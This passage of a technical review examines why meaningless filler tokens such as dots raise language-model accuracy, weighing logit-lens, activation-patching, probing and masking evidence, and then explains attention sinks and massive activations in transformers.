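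They had run the model with its weights rounded to four bits to save memory, so they also checked whether this compression affected the results. At the model's native eight-bit precision, the first number and the sum peaked at the same positions as before, but the second number peaked four positions later. That is a large shift in a row of ten dots, so the order of the numbers is better established than the exact dot that holds the second one.

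### Dots compared with written steps

While processing a row of dots, a model might compute the same steps that it would otherwise write out. Brauer and colleagues tested this on systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. If *b* = 50 and *c* = 2*b* − 21, then the steps for finding 2*c* − 29 give 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. They applied the logit lens to 500 problems without filler, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with written reasoning.

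Without filler, all the values appear at the answer position, with the early steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, the values appear in the same order of layers but are spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it. The model therefore seems to use the dots to spread its usual immediate calculation over more positions, rather than to imitate a written solution. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison of averages on a single task, and they don't claim that it shows the two methods use different algorithms.

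The values are not equally easy to find. The table shows how often each was among the five strongest numbers in the pooled filler readings, for problems that DeepSeek V3 solved:

| Step | In the example | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 50 | 22% |
| After the first multiplication | 100 | 42% |
| Middle variable | 79 | 95% |
| After the second multiplication | 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

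The starting value is the hardest to find, perhaps because the prompt already contains it and later positions can read it there. The middle variable, which the model has to compute, is the easiest. We wouldn't see this pattern if the dots only copied numbers from the prompt.

An earlier study of a much smaller model suggested that filler positions do hold the reasoning steps that would otherwise be written out. In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a four-layer model on Pfau and colleagues' 3SUM task, using lists of seven items. Half of the training examples had written reasoning and half had filler. With the logit lens, Bharadwaj found mostly numbers in the first two layers. Filler tokens began to appear among the top predictions in the third layer and dominated in the fourth, where the numbers dropped to second place.

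Bharadwaj then changed text generation so that whenever the first choice was a filler token, the software wrote the model's second choice instead. This produced readable reasoning steps, and according to the blog version, *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, the final answers always matched those given with filler. Bharadwaj concluded that the model does the reasoning in its lower layers and overwrites it with filler in the upper ones.

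The matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Each number that the software writes becomes the next input, so the model works from a written chain of thought, which it saw in half of its training, instead of from dots. It could calculate the answer differently from dots and still get the same result. The second-ranked numbers may also be predictions of what the chain-of-thought format would contain at that point.

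Another objection, from a commenter on the blog version, is that replacing each reasoning token with a constant token puts little pressure on a model to change its internal computation, so it isn't surprising that the original tokens remain readable. The commenter suggested harder tests, such as using fewer filler tokens than reasoning tokens or penalising the model if another model could work out the answer from what it wrote.

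### Swapping the dots between questions

The logit lens shows that numbers are present at the dots, but the model might not use them. To test this, Brauer and colleagues copied stored keys and values (the KV cache) from one question to another. This is a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace internal vectors from one run with those from another.

For the one-fact task, they ran swaps like the earlier one between Mozart and Bach on 500 pairs of questions that differ in the fact but add the same number. They replaced the keys and values at one question's filler positions, in every layer, with those from the other question, the donor, and left the rest of the cache unchanged. When the Bach question is the donor for the Mozart question, the donor's answer is 158 and the original answer is 128.

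With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the roughly 129,000 tokens the model could produce next. It became the model's output in 13% of the pairs, and in 22% of those where the model had answered the donor's question correctly and the other question wrongly. Swapping counting numbers also had an effect, and longer filler made the effect stronger.

The swap also worked for calculated values. Brauer and colleagues built 409 pairs of equation problems that end with the same arithmetic but have different middle variables. The swap raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. The model changed its answer in 34.7% of pairs but gave the donor's answer in only 6.4%.

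The most detailed test asked the model to add two atomic numbers, with 50 dots as filler. The questions came in pairs that shared one element and differed in the other, and the model had answered both correctly. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find the positions where the differing element's atomic number was the top reading for more than 15% of questions. They then replaced the whole filler region, only those positions, or only the other filler positions.

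| Positions replaced | Rise in rank, first number | Donor's answer given | Rise in rank, second number | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Where the lens finds the number (12 or 16) | 65 places | 4.4% | 49 places | 1.1% |
| The rest (41 or 37) | 12 places | 0.0% | 12 places | 0.2% |

Twelve of the 53 positions produce 93% of the effect for the first number, and 16 produce 85% for the second. The contributions don't add up to the total, because the effect isn't proportional to the number of positions changed. Brauer and colleagues tried three cut-offs, of which 15% was the lowest. The higher cut-offs selected fewer positions and captured less of the effect, which suggests that the model spreads each number over several dots.

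### What a partial swap proves

Both prompts in each pair have the same dots in the same places, so a transplant changes only the internal vectors. The large rises in the rank of the donor's answer are strong evidence that the dots hold information specific to the question and that the model uses it.

A changed answer is weaker evidence than a move towards the donor's answer. In about 28% of the equation pairs, the model switched to a number that was neither its original answer nor the donor's, and a transplant could cause that simply by disrupting the calculation. Other studies guard against this in how they score patches. *Test, then Route* (2026), which examines how models follow conditional rules, allows two possible answers and counts a switch only if they keep at least 30% of the probability between them. It also measures how far a patch moves the model:

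$$R=\frac{\text{score after the patch}-\text{score before}}{\text{donor's score}-\text{score before}}$$

The score is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. *R* is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if the model favours the donor's answer as strongly as it does in the donor's own run. Ranks don't measure how strongly the model favours an answer, because a token can climb from 96th to 11th place while its probability stays very small. This is consistent with the low rate of complete swaps.

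The dots could still matter a lot despite the low rate, because the answer position can attend to the original question after a transplant and so receives conflicting information from the question and the filler. A model that combines the two would often keep its original answer or produce a wrong one.

The transplants also can't show what form the information takes in the dots. The dots after the Bach question could contain his age, 65, or just the name "Bach", with the answer position looking up the age. Transplanting either would favour 158. The logit lens supports the first possibility, because it shows the retrieved numbers at the positions that matter most. But the same positions could also hold the name, and a transplant moves everything stored there.

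### Why animals help Qwen3-235B more than Fibonacci numbers

Baherwani and colleagues investigated why some kinds of filler work better than others in Qwen3-235B. They had the model count the variables in a piece of code, with ten solved examples and 100 tokens of filler. A list of animals improved accuracy considerably, while Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) helped only a little.

The order of the filler mattered. Fifty animal tokens followed by fifty Fibonacci tokens gave most of the benefit of a full list of animals. The reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. The causal mask lets the first half of the filler influence the vectors in the second half but not the other way round, which may be why the early tokens matter more.

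In a patching experiment, Baherwani and colleagues ran the model with Fibonacci numbers as filler but replaced the vectors at the filler positions with those from a run with animals as filler. They measured the effect with a ratio like *R*, where 1 means the patch closed the whole accuracy gap between the two fillers. The model has 94 layers, and the ratio was 0.95 at layer 0, 1.14 at layer 30, 0.54 at layer 50 and −0.13 at layer 70. Replacing the vector at a single position had no meaningful effect.

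Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit originates in the early layers, though they note that the early vectors may steer later computation without containing useful results. But vectors at layer 0 contain little beyond the identity of the tokens, so patching there is almost the same as giving the model animals as filler. The decline in higher layers is more informative. A patch at layer 30 still gives the full benefit of the animals, even though later positions have already read the Fibonacci vectors in all the layers below. A patch at layer 70 gives none. Later positions therefore seem to read what they need from the filler between these layers.

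Unlike the transplants in DeepSeek V3, which compared two questions, these patches compare two fillers, so they can show where the advantage of animals arises but not whether the filler holds any information about the code. To test for such information, Baherwani and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the average of the vectors at all the filler positions. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

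| Layer | No filler | Animals | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 15 | 48.7% | 59.3% | 50.0% |
| 30 | 53.3% | 67.3% | 54.0% |
| 45 | 41.3% | 60.7% | 51.3% |
| 60 | 56.7% | 65.3% | 53.3% |
| 75 | 56.0% | 70.0% | 54.7% |
| 90 | 48.0% | 69.3% | 44.7% |

At layer 0 the probes do no better than guessing, as expected, because the filler is the same for every problem. By layer 15 they predict the answer correctly about half the time or more, so the filler positions have received information about the code. The probe for animals does best from that layer on. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 problems. With a test set that small, the nine-point advantage of animals over Fibonacci numbers at layer 15 could be due to chance, but the 15-point advantage at layer 75 is unlikely to be.

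Baherwani and colleagues point out that a probe can find information the model doesn't use, and they didn't check for this by swapping filler vectors between different pieces of code. They also found that a probe on a single filler position learned nothing useful, whereas in DeepSeek V3 one position was often enough to read an atomic number. The two models may not store information differently, though, because the Qwen probes were trained to find the final answer, while the readings in DeepSeek V3 were easiest to interpret for the intermediate facts the model needed to reach it.

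## Whether the gains come from extra computation

DeepSeek V3 stores information about the question at filler dots and uses it when it answers. That doesn't settle why filler raises accuracy, especially in models whose internals outside researchers can't inspect. A row of dots also changes how the prompt looks, how the model distributes its attention, and how far the answer is from the question. Any of these changes could improve the answer without the model using the dots to process the question.

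### Filler as a cue

The gains might come from filler acting as a hint about what kind of answer is wanted. In 2023, a commenter on the blog post *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* suggested that GPT-4 might have improved on GSM8K because strange filler made the input look odd enough for the model to treat the question as hard. Another commenter raised a similar objection to Greenblatt's results with Claude Opus 4.5, saying that the prompt's mention of extra space to process the problem might suggest that accuracy matters.

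Greenblatt replied in the comments on *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* with new runs on the competition problems. Runs that included filler used the numbers from 1 to 300 in order.

| Prompt | Accuracy of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler, announced as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no announcement | 50.4% |
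| Filler, announced as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| No filler, but the usual announcement | 45.8% |

On 907 problems, the announcement alone adds about five correct answers, and filler without the announcement adds about 47. Baherwani and colleagues also removed the hint about filler from their prompt for Opus 4.5, and the model's accuracy on four-digit multiplication went from 80.7% to 80.8%.

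These controls only test the sentence about the filler, and the filler itself could still act as a cue. If it does, it should also work when it comes before the question. Baherwani and colleagues tried both placements with the word "pause" as filler:

| Task | No filler | Filler before the question | Filler after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 73.4% | 80.7% |
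| Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 44.2% | 52.5% |

The small changes with filler before the question could easily be chance. Both placements move the answer equally far from the start of the prompt, so its later position doesn't explain the gain. But only filler after the question separates the question from the answer, and the test can't rule out that this distance matters.

Greenblatt points out that the similar gain from repeating the problem is also evidence against the idea that filler tokens work as a cue. A second copy of the problem and a count to 300 would presumably be different cues.

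Another commenter proposed that the model tries slightly different approaches at different positions, in effect making several attempts at the problem. That would still be computation on the question, though less organised than dividing the problem into parts. None of these controls can distinguish between making several attempts and dividing the problem.

### Rescaled activations

Meaningless tokens can help even when they can't hold information about the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put a string of slashes between the system prompt, which contains the general instructions, and a maths question. Average scores rose for all six models they tested, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on the MATH-500 benchmark. Because the slashes came before the question, the causal mask prevented the models from using those positions to process it.

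Their explanation starts with attention in the first layer. In the earlier example of a head with scores of 2, 0 and 0, adding ten tokens that score 0 shrinks the weights on the three original tokens to 48% of what they were, and the new tokens share the remaining 52%. If the new tokens are identical, they all have the same value vector *v* in the first layer, so the head's new output is 0.48 times the old output plus 0.52 times *v*. In general,

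$$\text{output}_{\text{new}}=\lambda\cdot\text{output}+b$$

where λ is the scaling factor and *b* is the contribution of the meaningless tokens. Scaling a vector and then shifting it in this way is called an affine transformation.

The changed vectors then enter the layer's feed-forward network, where a function turns each intermediate result into an activation. Many activations are close to zero and contribute little. Shi and colleagues argue that the scaling and the shift spread the activations out, leaving fewer near zero and more with large values. They observed this change in the first layer of three models. They also found that, in MATH-500, digits, operators and conjunctions have more near-zero activations than other tokens. They hypothesize that the slashes strengthen the model's representation of tokens that matter for reasoning.

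The mathematical argument has a weak step. A constant shift doesn't by itself spread values out, so Shi and colleagues treat *b* as random noise with a mean of zero. This assumption conflicts with their earlier argument that identical tokens shift the outputs in nearly the same direction.

They then tried to get the benefit without the slashes. Their Activation Redistribution Module (ARM) changes the first layer's activations while the model runs, with no retraining. It measures how widely the activations are spread, uses this to decide which ones count as near zero, and moves those away from zero by random amounts while keeping their signs. The table compares percent accuracy with ARM and with meaningless tokens:

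| Model and test | Baseline | Meaningless tokens | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Across seven models and six tests of maths, science and coding, ARM never lowered a reported score. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, where Qwen2.5-7B solved four more problems, raising its score from 10.0% to 23.3%.

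However, Shi and colleagues used different ARM settings for different models and tests, and they found that badly chosen settings lower accuracy. If they chose the settings that scored best on those same tests, the gains are somewhat inflated. ARM's results also can't prove that slashes work by moving activations, since two changes can raise the same score for different reasons.

This mechanism is unlikely to explain the gains from filler after a question. The causal mask prevents the filler from changing the activations of the question's tokens, so only the activations of the filler and the few tokens after it, such as "Answer:", could change. Shi and colleagues' models also wrote out full solutions, so the slashes could affect every token of the reasoning.

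The two effects also respond differently to placement and to the kind of token. In a test of four placements with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slashes helped only between the system prompt and the question, whereas Opus 4.5 showed no clear gain from filler before the question. Shi and colleagues found that repeating the word "he" 55 times also helped, but adding an unrelated sentence did not. They explain that varied tokens have different value vectors, which disturb the meaning of the text instead of shifting it uniformly. Lorem ipsum also consists of varied tokens, yet it helped Opus 4.5 about as much as dots did.

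### Filler that cannot attend to the question

Evidence from one model suggests that the gains do not come from extra computation on the question. Baherwani and colleagues changed Qwen3-235B's attention mask during multiplication so that the filler positions could attend to each other but not to anything earlier. This made the vectors at those positions the same for every problem.

| Prompt and filler | No filler | Normal filler | Masked filler |
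|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples, counting | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| No worked examples, counting, separate runs | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Ten worked examples, random numbers | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

The gain remained every time the mask was applied. The exact figures warrant some caution because the two baselines without worked examples differ by more than 15 points, despite using the same task and model. Repeated runs with the same unmasked counting filler also ranged from 47.2% to 50.8%. This variation makes smaller effects hard to interpret, such as the 2.7-point drop when the filler positions could not attend to one another.

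Besides the shifts in attention or position mentioned earlier, the gain could come from the filler acting as a cue about the expected reply, because the mask still lets the answer position attend to the filler. Such a cue might matter more without worked examples, when the model has little else to show it what sort of reply is expected. The effect of filler does depend much more on its type in that setting. With 100 tokens of filler, the standard deviation of the gain across the 17 types is 5.2 points with no examples and 1.3 with two. But a cue is a less convincing explanation for the gain with ten examples, which averages about two points over five runs.

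### Changes in the form of the answer

Filler can also change a score by changing what the model writes. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler when it had ten worked examples. With 100 tokens of filler, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Filler | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Dots | +1.4 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Random numbers | −16.0 |
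| The word "pause" | −78.9 |
| Lorem ipsum | −89.9 |
| Animals | −90.6 |

The drops after word lists come from the long outputs described earlier, not from worse multiplication. When Baherwani and colleagues mixed Fibonacci numbers with animal names, a mix with one-quarter animal tokens was enough to produce replies so long that the server timed out.

When given no worked examples, the same model scored 0% with or without filler. Baherwani and colleagues take this as a sign that filler can't help a model that can't solve the task. But the model gets nine out of ten problems right after seeing ten examples, so the zero is more likely due to format.

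Changes in answer format could also produce false gains. If a model loses five points because it sometimes explains its answer instead of giving a number, filler that makes it answer briefly would recover those points without improving its arithmetic. This can't explain much of Opus 4.5's gain, because the model almost never wrote out its reasoning when its response was prefilled with "Answer:".

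Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, avoided the problem on multiple-choice questions by counting whichever of the letters A to D the model scored highest as its answer, so a model couldn't lose points by writing something else. They tested filler such as spaces, line breaks and full stops on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, without worked examples or special training. The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained up to 12.4 points, while Qwen2.5-14B gained far less.

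Jang and colleagues conclude that extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity. Their attention maps show that filler positions sometimes attend to the question or the answer options, but not that the model uses that information. A small model may also favour one answer letter regardless of the question, and filler that weakened this bias would raise the score too. Greenblatt found the opposite pattern, with the smaller and weaker models gaining least, although the tasks were different.

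They also varied the position of the filler, but only placed it just before or just after "Answer:". On maths problems, accuracy dropped sharply when the filler came after "Answer:". This is another format effect, probably because the model tended to continue the filler instead of answering. They did not try filler before the question, which would have been a better test of whether the model was working on the question during the filler.

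### Which controls rule out which explanations

The table includes two tests from earlier sections. One uses a single "Let me think." instead of many, and the other transplants stored filler vectors between questions.

| Control | Result | Evidence against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove the announcement | Opus 4.5 keeps its gain | A cue in the instructions | A cue in the filler itself |
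| Put the filler before the question | Opus 4.5 shows no clear gain | A cue in the filler; a later position in the sequence | An effect of distance between question and answer |
| Write "Answer:" for the model | Opus 4.5 keeps its gain and almost never reasons openly | A change of format | All the other explanations |
| Write "Let me think." only once | Gemini 2.5 Flash does worse than with many repeats | A mere switch into reasoning mode | Computation; a cue that grows with length |
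| Mask the filler from all earlier text | Qwen3-235B keeps its gain on multiplication | Computation on the question | A cue; attention; position |
| Move activations without adding tokens | Small models improve at written maths | The need for extra positions in that setting | Any explanation for filler after the question |
| Transplant filler vectors from another question | DeepSeek V3 moves towards the other question's answer | The view that filler only acts as a cue or regulates attention | Other contributions to the gain |

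For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the gain comes from something other than computation on the question. The same model's gains on counting variables in code remain unexplained because Baherwani and colleagues did not report a masking test on this task. The model can't use Shi and colleagues' slashes for computation on the question, and Jang and colleagues' experiments don't separate the possible causes. For models trained with pause tokens, another possible explanation is that the pauses changed what the model learned.

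Extra computation on the question best explains Opus 4.5's gains on arithmetic and multiplication, although the evidence is indirect. The controls make it less likely that the gains come from a cue, a change of format or a shift in absolute position. Distance between the question and the answer may also contribute, but it isn't necessary for a gain, because repeating the problem helps about as much even though the last copy comes right before the answer.

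The evidence for extra computation is strongest for DeepSeek V3, where transplants between questions move the answer towards the other question's answer. This would not happen if the dots only acted as a cue or absorbed attention. But the transplants don't measure how much of the gain depends on the transplanted information, since the model could be using the dots to carry facts it would otherwise read directly from the question. On systems of equations, Brauer and colleagues found calculated values at the dots, so extra computation probably accounts for most of the 30-point gain there. Blocking DeepSeek V3's dots from attending to the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did with Qwen3-235B, would show how much of that gain remains.

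## Attention sinks in language models

In a typical language model, the first token in the sequence receives the most attention because the attention weights in each head have to add up to one. Unlike filler dots, this token can't hold information about the question, which comes after it.

Suppose a head can attend to five tokens and gives each a score of 0. Each token then gets a weight of 0.2, and the head outputs the average of the five value vectors. That average is usually not zero, so the head changes the position's vector even though no token matched its query. If the first token's score is 8 instead, its exponential is about 2,981, compared with 1 for each of the others, so it gets 99.87% of the weight. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is also close to zero.

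The first token needs a higher score in longer texts to get the same share of the weight. With 4,000 other tokens instead of four, a score of 8 gives it only 43% of the weight, and it needs a score of about 15 to get 99.87% again.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a strong sink can switch a head off only if its value vector is small. Suppose the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than *V*, and the head's output is no longer than δ. The sink's value vector $v_s$ then satisfies

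$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

In the five-token example, ε is about 0.0013, so the output can stay below 1% of *V* only if the length of the sink's value vector is at most about 1.1% of *V*. A sink with a longer value vector adds nearly the same vector to every position that attends to it, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Their experiments on trained models use vision transformers, but the bound holds for any softmax head.

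### What happens without the first tokens

Researchers noticed this pattern years before it had its current name. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT often attend to the separator token, which marks the boundary between passages. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists this among several early observations of heads that seemed to do nothing.

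Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to handle conversations of any length without an ever-growing KV cache. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits the cache's size, but models broke down as soon as the conversation's first tokens left it.

The table shows perplexity on text from books, with the same total cache size in every row. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

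| Model | Recent tokens only | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

In the five-token example, deleting the first token raises each remaining token's weight from 0.03% to 25%. A head that was effectively off now outputs the average of four unrelated value vectors, and this happens in many heads at once.

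The content of the first tokens hardly matters. On one book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5.40 with the first four tokens and 5,158 without them. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was 5.60.

Xiao and colleagues think Llama-2 needs several sinks because its training texts didn't begin with a consistent token. Its developers put a start marker before each paragraph but cut the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token. To test this explanation, Xiao and colleagues trained small models with 160 million parameters. A model that always saw the same learned token at the start needed to keep only that one, while an ordinary model did slightly better with two initial tokens than with one.

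Keeping four initial tokens in the cache lets existing models process texts of 4 million tokens or more, but they still can't use anything that has left the cache.

### How a token becomes a sink

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B have one. The figure is still 91% when the input is random tokens, so the sink doesn't depend on the text making sense.

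In many models, the sink token's vector contains a few enormous numbers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found up to four of these in Llama-2-7B, among about 40,000 numbers in one layer's vectors for a short sentence. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was about 0.2. The enormous numbers always occurred in the same two entries of a vector, at the first token and sometimes at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

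The model needs these numbers, but they don't carry information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set the four numbers to zero, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they replaced the numbers with their averages over 100 other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. Constants therefore work as well as the values the model computes for each text.

A vector of 4,096 entries, in which two are 2,500 and 1,500 and the rest are about 0.2, shows how large numbers attract attention. Before attention, the model divides each vector by its root mean square, which is about 46 here. The two large entries become about 55 and 33, and the others shrink to about 0.004. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so the model computes the key and the value from a nearly fixed direction.

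Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama-3-8B is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries at other positions. The attention score depends on both length and direction, and the close match in direction makes the score high despite the short key. The first token's value vector is also short, as Fesser and colleagues' bound requires for switching a head off.

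Gu and colleagues trained a series of models with about 60 million parameters to find out when sinks form. Sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps and were weaker with low learning rates. They didn't appear when there was too little training data. They formed with every type of position signal tested, and also without one.

The sink can form at positions other than the first. When every training sequence had the same token in the second or third position, the sink formed there. When the first two tokens of every sequence were random, it mostly moved to the second token. Training thus seems to place the sink on a token that is available to nearly all later positions and whose content the model can do without.

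### One mechanism or several

Several studies from 2026 try to explain why the first token in particular develops such an unusual vector. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to averaging. At later positions, an attention head averages several value vectors, which tends to cancel their differences. For example, the average of ten independent values has a tenth of the variance of a single value. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector isn't averaged with any others.

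In Llama-2-7B, this difference activates a few neurons with unusually large weights in an early feed-forward network. The strongest neuron writes mainly to a few entries in the vector, including one of the two where Sun and colleagues found massive activations. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by preventing a token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token, and it became a new sink. Increasing the difference between a token's attention output and the average also created a sink, but making the output vector longer did not.

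Two other studies trace massive activations to a specific place in the network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied slashes in maths prompts) found that they arise in a single layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, where the normalisation step and the feed-forward network together amplify the first token's vector. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one entry in the input to such a feed-forward network determines whether a token develops them. Both findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' account, since they describe how a model amplifies the first token once it stands out.

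By contrast, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces that model's sink to the vector GPT-2 adds to the first token to mark its position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns this vector into one with massive activations. Attention heads in later layers add a fixed vector to every query, and the first token's key closely matches that fixed vector.

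| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the first token's own content | 56.1% |
| Remove the fixed part of the queries | 25.1% |
| Mark the first position as if it were the second | 1.7% |

After the last change, the first token still attends only to itself, so its value still isn't averaged with other tokens' values, but the sink almost disappears. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain the sink in GPT-2. GPT-2's mechanism also isn't universal, because many models with sinks lack at least one of its parts. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures form sinks in different ways.

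Massive activations may not always come before the sink. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) recorded the first layer where at least half of the heads attended strongly to the first position. In a Qwen3 model, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40. The sudden jump in activations came at layer 6 for both groups, so the sink formed before the jump for the 10 prompts. Yang and Song used a strict criterion for the jump, so a smaller rise could have come earlier. They also found subtler changes across many tokens' vectors, most clearly two to three layers before a sink formed.

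### Switching heads off and limiting mixing

Barbero and colleagues describe a head that switches off by attending to a sink. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, one head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector in their example and the apostrophe the longest, so the head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

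"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that sinks protect the model from over-mixing, in which repeated attention makes the vectors at different positions too similar. If two tokens have values 0 and 1, and each layer moves the second value halfway towards the first, the difference after ten layers is only about 0.001. If a sink absorbs most of the attention, so that each layer moves the value only 5% of the way, about 60% of the difference remains. Real transformers add attention's output to the existing vector, which also slows the mixing.

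If this idea is right, models with more layers or longer training texts should develop stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of training data the same. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

They also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. The share of heads giving more than 80% of their attention to the start marker rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. However, Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. Their 30% threshold may have hidden some differences, because nearly every head in models such as Llama-3-8B passes it.

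In the most direct test of over-mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much more when they removed the start marker. But part of this increase could arise because the model wasn't trained to run without the marker. In their own small models, removing a marker that had always come first in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the removal badly disrupted those models in general.

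The two explanations are related, since switching off a head also stops it from mixing information. The evidence for switching off is more direct because it comes from the behaviour of individual heads. The results on training length fit both explanations, since a head has more irrelevant tokens to ignore in a longer text.

### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that, for one simple task, no softmax model without a sink can do as well as one with a sink, so the sink in that case is not just a by-product of training.

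The input is a start marker followed by tokens with random content, one of which is labelled as the trigger. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens so far except the start marker, and at every other position it has to output zero. The task is a simplified version of what heads like the one for apostrophes do, which is to act only under a certain condition.

In a sequence made up of a start marker, A, B and a trigger, the head's output must be zero at B and depend on A at the trigger. If the head gives A 10% of its attention at B, A's value vector must be close to zero, or it would show up in the output. The same holds for a whole range of tokens that could appear in A's place. But the head uses the same value vectors at the trigger, and it can't recover A's content from a vector close to zero. The only solution is to keep the value vectors informative and give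 nearly all the attention to the start marker until the trigger appears.

The theorem applies to a single attention layer. If the model's worst error is small enough, then with probability close to one, every position except the trigger gives nearly all its attention to the start marker. Ran-Milo measures the worst error over all inputs, so a model can't avoid this attention pattern by having value vectors that happen to cancel on most inputs.

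The result is weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions, but the theorem doesn't identify which. In Ran-Milo's experiments, a model with four layers and four heads per layer solved the task with sinks in some heads but not in others.

This result depends on softmax. Ran-Milo also proves that a single layer can solve the task without a sink if it uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one, so all the weights can be zero at ordinary positions. Consistent with the theorems, trained models formed sinks with softmax but not with ReLU.

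The models in the proof have only attention layers, with no feed-forward networks or residual stream. In a full transformer, a later feed-forward network might cancel a head's unwanted output, so the theorem doesn't prove that a language model needs sinks, but it shows why reducing them can be difficult. Ran-Milo warns that penalising attention to the start marker may weaken a head's ability to switch off, or may move the sink to another position, head or layer.

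### What a sink can hold

The first position can attend only to itself, so a fixed start marker has the same keys and values in the question about Mozart as in the one about Bach. Swapping these keys and values between the two questions, as Brauer and colleagues did with those of the filler dots, would change nothing.

Some models don't use a start marker, so their first token can be any word. Its vector could encode, at most, which word it was. Qwen3-4B has no start marker, and Shi, Wang and colleagues found that after layer 7 its first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for different inputs, so even this information seems to fade.

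A head can still attend to the first token more for one question than for another. But the difference comes from the query at the later position, so the information about the question is at that position, not at the sink. A first-token sink with a longer value vector can add only a constant to later positions, apart from any trace of the first word. Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama-2-7B, where the tokens with massive activations added nearly the same vector at every position.

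Attention sinks can disappear when a sequence consists of one repeated token. In models such as Llama, position affects only the attention scores, so a repeated token has the same value vector at every position, and any weighted average of those vectors is the same too. Every position ends up with the first token's vector, and attention spreads out over all the positions. Gu and colleagues found that on such sequences, the share of heads with a first-token sink dropped to zero in the Llama and Mistral models they tested. A row of dots after a question avoids this because the dots can also attend to the question.

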